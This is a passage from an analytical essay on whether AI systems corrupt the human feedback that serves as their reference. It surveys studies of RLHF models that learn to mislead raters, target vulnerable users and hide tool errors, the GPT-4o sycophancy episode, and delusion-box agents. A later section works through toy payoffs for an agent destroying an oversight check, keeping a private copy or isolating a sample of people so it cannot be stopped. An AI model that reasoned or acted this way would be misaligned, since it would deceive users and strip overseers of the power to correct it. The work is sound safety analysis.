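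A developer can therefore replace most human ratings without losing the reference, as long as some people still check the answers independently. The number of checks needed depends on how quickly the assistant and the judge change.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Paying people for ratings doesn't guarantee that people produce them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarize abstracts of medical research. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model.

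That was a small sample, and summarizing is a task people would readily hand to a chatbot. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model on a similar task. Use fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and disabled copy and paste. The AI-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled one another.

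This may not matter to someone who just wants good summaries, but the data are corrupt for anyone who wants to know how people would summarize the abstracts or which answer people prefer, even though every record has a real person's name on it. If a developer validates an AI judge against such workers, the comparison may partly be between one language model and another.

### When people's own judgement drifts

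Even people who answer for themselves may have learned their answers from an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this through experiments with about 1,400 people.

In one experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The correct answer was "sad" half the time, but people said "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this bias and classified the group as sad about 65% of the time. New participants then did the task while seeing the network's answers, and their own initial judgements shifted from about 50% "sad" to about 56%.

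The shift was larger than when people saw other people's answers, partly because the network's bias was stronger and partly because they gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI. In another experiment, people who interacted with an accurate AI became more accurate. So an AI can improve or damage human judgement, depending on how accurate the AI is.

The experiments used short sessions and artificial tasks, with faces most people had no strong opinions about. They don't show how long the bias lasts or whether it extends to questions people care about. But they do show a full loop in which a model picked up a small bias from people, amplified it, and passed it on to other people. Ratings from those people would no longer be an independent check on the model.

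People can also lose a skill because an AI does part of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish medical centres. The centres had begun using an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

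The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. A fall this large within three months would be surprising if loss of skill were the only cause. The study needs repeating before anyone relies on the figure.

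If the effect is real, it would distort evaluations of the AI. Suppose doctors using the AI find adenomas in 30% of examinations. That is 1.6 percentage points more than unaided doctors found before the AI arrived, but 7.6 points more than unaided doctors found three months later, even though the AI hasn't improved. The difference alone can't show whether the AI got better or the doctors got worse, just as comparing the kilogram with its copies can't show which of them has changed.

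The researchers could tell that the doctors' detection rate had fallen, because they had records from before the doctors started using the AI and a laboratory can check under a microscope whether a growth is an adenoma. Developers who collect people's opinions of chatbot answers can also keep old records, but they have no laboratory test for whether an opinion has got worse.

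## Whether language models trained on misled approval lose knowledge or stop reporting it

Researchers can train a language model to win approval on questions with known answers, then check separately whether the model's answers are right and whether people accept the wrong ones.

Suppose training on misled approval has left the medical assistant always answering that the drug works. Several things could have happened to it:

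- It has lost the knowledge. No question, however anyone words it, would get the missing trial's result out of it.
- It has the knowledge but doesn't report it. A different question, or a look at its internal activity, would reveal the result.
- Its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. It might say it is 95% sure of claims that come true 60% of the time, whether or not it has lost any knowledge.

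If language models trained on misled approval lose knowledge, that would support the view that corrupting feedback makes a system itself less accurate, whereas if they keep the knowledge but stop reporting it, that would support the view that the system keeps an accurate world model. Misplaced confidence could fit either view, depending on its cause.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a difficult problem.

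For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's earlier judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with two or three simple tests of their own.

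The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
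|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more accurate than before. The percentages for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase doesn't come from raters making less effort either.

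The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing statistics, picked helpful fragments of the passage, and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

This makes approval much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that half of all answers are right and that raters accept 80% of the right ones both before and after training (both figures are invented). With the Chatbot Arena reward, an accepted answer would be right 63% of the time before training but only 53% afterwards, barely above the 50% rate for all answers.

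Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were correct. Those models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment doesn't establish whether the models knew that their wrong answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on their model. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe may have missed the knowledge, or the model may not have had it, because a model can learn a persuasive style that works for any answer it gives. The raters clearly became a worse reference, but this doesn't show whether the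 model's own understanding of the passage or the problem got worse too.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that knowledge survives. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

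In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to go. The model seems to have hidden an error it knew about, but because the tool always failed in this setting, it could instead have learned to report success without taking the error into account.

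In a more informative setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as returning to drug use, and the researchers made only some of them reward the model for encouraging it. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still target them when they were not described as gullible.

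The same network produced both kinds of advice, so training had taught it when to withhold the sound advice rather than erasing it. This favours the view that a system can corrupt its feedback and keep its knowledge. In this case, the system used information about people to do so.

The model's written reasoning complicates this. When Williams and colleagues let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's description. If that reasoning reflects what the network computes, training distorted the model's view of what was good for vulnerable users, as the third position would predict. But written reasoning can be a rationalization, and the researchers don't draw a firm conclusion from it.

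Such targeting is hard to notice. An evaluator who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98^50). The model scored about the same as before on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

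The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. It shows that a small group of exploitable raters can be enough for a model to learn manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

### What a model claims and what it answers when asked directly

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model believes separately from what it claims. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. The researchers studied shopping assistants that could see a list of each product's features, while the customer saw only the prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and they varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left this out.

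They compared two small language models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows:

| What the list said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers measured the model's belief by asking it, outside the sales conversation, whether the product had the feature. The model had to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and they took the probability it gave to "1" as its belief. Another language model recorded what the assistant had claimed in its reply to the customer.

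After training, the assistants claimed features much more often, even features they gave a low probability when asked directly. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

The trained assistants also misled customers with true statements. One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant recommended the cheapest model, saying it "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the list didn't specify its filter. Such misleading statements became more common after training and nearly twice as harmful to customers' choices, while more than 80% of the assistants' answers received the top rating. The medical assistant's answer about the two small trials is misleading in the same way.

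### How good is the measure of belief?

Liang and colleagues summarize the gap between belief and claim in a *Bullshit Index*:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and 1 means that they are unrelated. For example, suppose a model gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of having a feature:

| Products it claims have the feature | Index |
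|---|---|
| The 0.9 and 0.7 products | 0.05 |
| The 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 products | 0.27 |
| The 0.9 and 0.1 products | 1 |

Training raised the index by about 0.29 (95% confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.36), but the index doesn't measure whether the beliefs got worse. If training halved all four probabilities in the example, the correlation would stay the same, and so would the index. A model that claimed the feature for only the 0.3 and 0.1 products would also score 0.05, because a consistent liar's claims follow its beliefs in reverse. The index would be undefined for a model that claimed every product had the feature, because correlation requires the claims to vary.

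The direct question has problems too. It allows only yes or no, so a model without the relevant information must still favour one of them. Its answer may also depend on the wording or the order of the options. The same trained network produces the answer, so if it had learned to mislead in general, it might mislead here too. A wrong answer therefore wouldn't prove that the information was gone, though a correct one is good evidence that it is still available. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers may not fully capture its uncertainty.

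The paper's supplementary result for GPT-4o-mini appears to be misprinted. It lists a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but that correlation should give an index of 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would give the reported index. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison before and after training.

The more important limitation is that the product's features were in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model could still read a list, not whether it still remembered facts it had learned in pretraining. The result is good evidence that training on approval can make a model's claims diverge from the information available to it. It does not show that a model would retain knowledge it had stopped using through years of retraining.

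### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Researchers often summarize probabilistic calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Cleo, the overconfident weather forecaster described earlier, would have an error of 0.09, because each forecast was 9 percentage points too extreme.

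OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had raised GPT-4's calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 on a set of multiple-choice questions. Post-training included learning from human feedback, but the comparison doesn't show that misled raters caused the change.

A simple calculation shows why even perfect graders could have this effect. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B 30%. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to what actually comes next, so its expected penalty is smallest if it gives A a probability of 70%. Now suppose that a developer gives the model one point for each right answer. If it chooses A with probability π, its average reward is:

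0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

This is highest when π is 1, so the model does best by always choosing A. It retains the information needed to pick the better answer, but the probability it gives to A no longer indicates how likely A is to be right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports results consistent with this from a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which developers had also trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective, since only the objective used for the first two versions rewards accurate probabilities.

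*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found the same problem in models trained without approval, on mathematical problems whose answers a computer could check. All the models were already overconfident, with errors above 0.3, and reinforcement learning made this worse. So overconfidence after reinforcement learning isn't good evidence that a system has lost its reference, because it can appear even when the reference is nearly perfect.

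Developers can change the reward to correct it. One possibility is to ask the model to state its confidence *q* along with its answer, and to subtract a penalty if the two don't match:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model averages 0.49 by stating 70% but only 0.40 by stating 100%. The model's average is always highest when it states the actual chance.

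Such methods only partly work. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models often keep stating the same few confidence values even after training that takes confidence into account. One method left a model with a calibration error of 29% and most of its stated confidence values near the top of the scale. Supervised training in stating confidence beforehand spread the values out and improved calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that earlier attempts to train accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduced performance.

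None of these rewards would help the medical assistant's developer, because they depend on someone knowing whether the answer is right. If misled raters mark the answers, *c* records their verdict. In the earlier example, the assistant gave the drug a 20% chance of working but thought the raters were 95% likely to believe that it works. It would earn the most by saying that it is 95% confident, which would match the raters' verdicts but be 75 points above its own estimate for the drug.

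### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models admit that they don't know an answer, which is related to calibration. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

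Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put the rate at 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the firm's description implies, the model got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% not answered correctly that it got wrong, would then be roughly 57%.

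Knowing more and guessing less are clearly separate. A small model called LFM3-1.7B had a hallucination rate of only 8%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in an earlier generation of models tested on the original questions, but its hallucination rate was 86%.

A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate, at 100% on 60 questions, 60% on another 20 and 10% on the last 20. Guessing raises the expected net score when the chance of being right is above 50%, so the model should answer the first 80 questions. It would get 72 right and 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 29%, because 8 of the 28 questions it didn't get right were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

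The figures also don't show why models differ. Their developers use different pretraining data, rewards and instructions about when to answer, and nobody has varied only the human feedback. The low rates do show that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent guessing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of misleading approval in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

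The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

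Before the release, OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy before release | Did not exist |

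OpenAI went ahead with the model because users in the trial had responded well. But OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train the model. If people like flattery in the moment, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. The trial was therefore not an independent reference, much as the BIPM could not use its working standards to detect the mass they had all lost.

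The experts came closest to an independent check, although they complained about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and within two days it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Human feedback therefore helped reveal the error as well as cause it.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had forgotten any facts. The company had misjudged what was good for its users, which fits the view that corrupted approval mainly damages knowledge of what people want. But this was the developer's error, and the account doesn't show whether the model's own representation of users had changed. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns from hands-on testing even when trials with users look good.

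## Whether an agent would protect a reference it does not control

OpenAI could correct its flattering update because users' reactions and its own monitoring still showed that something was wrong. A more capable system might foresee such a correction and be able to prevent it. Whether that system would leave the feedback alone depends on its goal and on who else can see the feedback. According to the argument that corrupting feedback makes a system less accurate, a competent system would leave it alone because it needs the feedback to find its own mistakes.

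### An agent that can rewrite what it observes

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program for altering the next observation. At first the box alters nothing.

Ring and Orseau studied four versions of AIXI, each with a different goal. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. It also plans perfectly, so its choices depend only on its goal and beliefs. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

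The *reward seeker* wants as much reward as possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least *P* on average. Not using it earns at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once:

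P > P × r + (1 − P), or P > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold rises from 67% when *r* is 0.5 to 91% when *r* is 0.9, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. The agent can learn about the box by exploring, so its probability may eventually pass any such threshold.

The *goal seeker* wants to observe that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Suppose that reaching the goal honestly takes 10 steps, while three fake observations from the box would satisfy the agent. If *P* is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least *P*/2³ and the honest route at most 1/2¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

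The *prediction seeker* gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it thinks the box is more likely than not to exist, it programs the box to show something easier to predict than the real world, such as an endless row of zeros. Its predictions are then always right, so checking them against its observations would reveal no problem.

The prediction seeker's only goal is to predict accurately, yet it destroys its only source of information about the world. This counts against the view that an agent that aims for accuracy would protect its reference. The prediction seeker resembles a recommender that lowers its error by making its users easier to predict.

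The *knowledge seeker* wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently. They present all these results as informal arguments rather than full proofs.

They compare the reward seeker to a person on drugs, but point out that it can still reason and receive information from the world, because it needs to falsify only its reward and not the rest of its observation. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving that information.

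### When others can change the agent

So far nothing can harm an agent that uses the box. Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's program, which gives the agent something to lose:

| Agent | With a delusion box | If the world can also rewrite its program |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Fakes its reward but can still see | Behaves like an agent that wants only to survive |
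| Goal seeker | Fakes the observations it wants | May look for safety before using the box, or pursue the goal honestly |
| Prediction seeker | Makes its observations predictable | Needs to watch for threats, but watching causes prediction errors |
| Knowledge seeker | Mostly leaves the box off | Still wants to learn, but takes fewer risks |

In a simplified case, the reward seeker is equivalent to a survival agent. If someone replaces the agent's program with one that leaves the box showing a reward of 0, the agent loses all future reward, so its best policy is to prevent the replacement. This gives it a practical reason to keep watching the world for threats.

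The people who rate an agent that learns from human feedback may also be able to modify it. A reward seeker would want to know their plans and abilities but wouldn't need honest ratings from them. Ring and Orseau mention that the goal seeker could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only negotiating sounds compatible with leaving people in control.

Avoiding modification can also stop an agent from learning. In one example, a survival agent learns that a certain action deletes its program for one step, and it never tries the action again. It therefore would not detect if the action later became harmless.

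### Goals that refer to the world

Three of the four agents use the box because their goals refer to their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed goals that refer to the world instead. The agent first learns a model of the world, then judges how well things are going by the state of the world in that model. Hibbard's example is a dog owner who can't see or hear the dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen. An owner who wants the dogs to be well has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

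In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite what it sees. If it watches the switch, it averages 0.875, because it is always right on the three steps when the switch stays put and right half the time when the position is redrawn. It averages only 0.5 if it overwrites its observations, because it then has to guess. Faking a correct observation earns no points, because the goal refers to the switch itself.

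In another example, the world follows a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. An agent that blinded itself could follow the cycle from memory for a while, but after about 70 steps there would be an even chance that a disruption had occurred. Hibbard notes that if there were no disruptions, an agent that had learned the cycle would no longer need to observe it. As in the earlier tracking example, an agent has most reason to keep a reference for things that change unpredictably.

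Hibbard proves that such an agent wouldn't rewrite its own goal so that a delusion would satisfy it, provided that nothing outside the agent can alter its program and that it changes itself only for a definite improvement. It would judge the change by its current goal, and by that goal a deluded future is worse.

Hibbard shows that agents avoid the delusion box in two simple examples, not in general. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent can recognize John Smith and tell whether he is healthy. The agent's model may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short summary of the idea, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

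If the medical assistant had a goal of this kind, such as its patients' health, it would have reason to find out whether the drug works, but it could still mislead its raters. Ring and Orseau's box and Hibbard's version of it change only what the agent observes, so neither analysis covers an agent that keeps its own observations accurate while falsifying what everyone else sees.

### Why free information is worth having

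There is also a general argument for keeping a reference. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free information before deciding never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Ahmed and Salow set out the proof and its assumptions in *Don't Look Now*.

Suppose an agent must choose between projects A and B. One pays 10 and the other pays nothing, and the agent is 70% sure that A pays. If it chooses now, it takes A and expects 7. If a perfect check first identifies the one that pays, the agent expects 10.

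Now suppose that the check is right only 90% of the time, whichever project pays:

| | Check favours A | Check favours B |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 63% | 7% |
| B pays | 3% | 27% |

If the agent follows the check, it picks the right project 90% of the time (63% + 27%) and expects a payoff of 9. If the check were right only 60% of the time, A would remain the better choice whatever the result, so the agent would ignore the check and still expect 7.

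In general, let *h* be a possible state of the world, *p* a possible result of the check, and *a*(*h*) what act *a* pays in state *h*. Good's theorem is:

Σ_p max_a Σ_h P(h and p) × a(h) ≥ max_a Σ_h P(h) × a(h)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could pick the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax policy for each US state. It can do at least as well as one that must apply a single policy everywhere.

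The theorem gives an agent a reason not to corrupt a useful signal. If the agent lowered the check's accuracy from 90% to 60%, its expected payoff would fall from 9 to 7.

### When the theorem doesn't apply

The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing by looking, and that looking doesn't affect anything the success of the agent's options depends on. It also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023) that without this certainty, rationality can require an agent to refuse free information.

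Ahmed and Salow add a stranger exception. In their example, you glance at an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points at 53, your evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, you become two-thirds confident that it is odd. If you were betting on odd or even, you would do better not to look. Some philosophers dispute this description of the evidence, but a reference that reliably made its user more confident in the wrong answer would be worse than none.

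For human feedback, the most important exception involves other people's reactions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces the point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that when someone acquires information, others' responses can leave people worse off. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes an example from a textbook by Martin Osborne. Two players are in one of two possible situations. One player, whom we can call Beth, has a safe option and two risky ones. Each risky option is best in one situation and worst in the other. If neither player knows which situation they are in, Beth plays safe, the other player cooperates, and both get a payoff of 2.

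If Beth learns the situation and the other player knows that she has, the other player expects her to take a risky option and responds defensively. Beth then gets at most 1.5. If she could learn the situation without the other player finding out, she would lose nothing, because she could still play safe.

### A check that the overseers can also see

Human feedback usually informs the developers as well as the system. Suppose the agent that is 70% sure of project A gets nothing if its overseers stop it, and running the perfect check gives them a 40% chance of doing so.

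| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Runs the check, which the overseers can also see | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Destroys the check and chooses A | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Keeps a private copy and destroys the public check | 10 |

Without a private copy, the agent prefers to destroy the check, even though it knows the check is perfect. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information does the agent no harm, because this check might get the agent stopped.

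If the agent is already right with probability *c*, its expected payoff is 10*c* without the check and 10(1 − *s*) with it, where *s* is the chance of being stopped. It destroys the check if *s* is greater than 1 − *c*. An agent that is 70% sure will accept up to a 30% chance of being stopped, but one that is 99% sure will accept only 1%. More capable agents will often be surer of their choices, so they will have less reason to tolerate a check that others can use to stop them.

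An agent with a private copy has reason to destroy the public check if leaving it in place carries even a tiny chance of being stopped, provided nobody would notice the destruction. Overseers could respond by stopping agents that they catch destroying checks. If the agent is caught and stopped with probability *d*, destroying the check is worth 7(1 − *d*) without a private copy and 10(1 − *d*) with one. Leaving the check alone is worth 6, so the agent will accept a risk of up to about 14% without a private copy and 40% with one.

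The example assumes that the overseers want something other than the agent's payoff. If they stopped the agent only when it had chosen the wrong project, it would lose nothing by being stopped. And if the agent's goal were to give the overseers what they want, as in the off-switch game, their decision to stop it would be useful information.

As in the earlier tracking example, an agent can copy ratings before it forges them, but it can't copy the informed opinions of raters it has misled. The medical assistant could still get informed opinions if it avoided misleading some people.

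### Is a sample of people enough?

Suppose half of all patients would accept nausea from the drug in return for three more months of life. A random sample of 1,000 well-informed patients would normally give this figure to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3. An assistant could therefore keep 1,000 patients well informed, mislead everyone else, and still know fairly accurately what patients in general would choose if they knew the facts. Netflix already uses holdout groups in much the same way for ordinary product testing.

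An agent also would not have to treat the people in its sample well. The BIPM protected the prototype kilogram by locking it in a safe and rarely using it. An agent that valued people only as a reference might similarly isolate them, since it needs only their answers.

Some writers argue that an AI's desire for knowledge would protect people more generally. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity makes the world more interesting. *AI Needs Us?*, a forum post, claims that an AI trying to maximize its knowledge would avoid destroying people because no model of people could replace them.

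Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is the closest formal counterpart to Musk's proposal. Its goal is to learn about every part of its world, presumably including people, but that goal doesn't distinguish between watching people and running experiments that harm them.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, similarly objects that an AI that cared only about truth could find better uses for its resources than keeping people healthy and free. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that being useful as a trading partner doesn't protect people from an AI that could turn their atoms into a better partner. These objections are weaker against an agent whose goal is to learn what people want, because it can't learn that from a replacement.

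### What a free population can find that a sample can't

The best reply is that the agent can use a sample to answer only the questions it thinks to ask. Suppose a drug has a dangerous side effect in one patient in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 patients would have about a 90% chance of including nobody with the side effect (0.9999^1000). Among 10 million patients, about 1,000 would have it, and some of them or their doctors might notice a pattern. The agent couldn't choose the right patients in advance without already knowing what to look for.

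*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* suggests something similar about unfamiliar situations, where even very capable systems may struggle. People who live in many different ways are more likely to run into such situations before the agent does.

People's independence matters too, as the essay discussed earlier, HackerNoon's *Alignment Is Not About Values. It's About Error Detection*, argues. A standard formula shows how much correlated errors weaken a signal. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* people's answers is as precise as the average of this many independent people's:

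n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between people's answers is 0.1, a sample of 1,000 people gives only about as much information as 10 independent people. The answers of a captive sample who lived in the same place and read the same things could easily become this correlated.

However, the formula gives a better reason to value people's independence than their number. With the same correlation, 8 billion people are also worth only 10 independent ones. The HackerNoon essay itself suggests that a sample of a thousand people with time to deliberate can produce a much richer signal than surveys.

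The value of a free population therefore depends on how bad the unforeseen mistakes might be. Suppose an agent with a private sample has a 99% chance of earning 10 and a 1% chance of making a mistake that only a free population would have caught. A free population would always catch the mistake, but would also stop the agent 40% of the time, which leaves it with an average of 6. If the mistake loses the agent 100, the private sample is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and the agent prefers it. If the loss is 1,000, the private sample is worth −0.1, and the agent does better to leave people free. The two options are equal when the loss is 390.

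These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To reason this way, an agent would have to believe that it might be making serious mistakes it can't identify, and that people would catch them when its own instruments and other AI systems would not. Those beliefs may be true of today's systems, but this reasoning gives people less protection as AI systems get better at finding such mistakes themselves.

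### Removing the motive

Designers could instead try to build systems that gain nothing by corrupting a reference. Decoupled approval, described earlier, does this for some kinds of tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, an idealized agent intended to avoid the reward hijacking that Ring and Orseau predicted. However, its algorithm requires too much computation to run.

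A more recent proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in what follows from its answers. It would work in three stages:

1. Software converts each source into a record of who claimed what. "The drug works" becomes "this company said that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence go in as facts.
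2. Developers train the predictor to estimate the probability of each statement, given a fixed set of these records. During training it also has to estimate whether the claims themselves are true.
3. A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It first asks the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

The effects of the predictor's answers never influence its training. Developers can't reward it for those effects, or choose between versions by how accurate each was after release. The rule about choosing versions matters because, in the earlier simulation of a news site, repeatedly copying the most accurate recommenders favoured ones that changed their users.

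LawZero's predictor is scored only on data that already exist, so making the world more predictable would not improve its score. This is the main difference from Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, which takes actions to make its future predictions come true.

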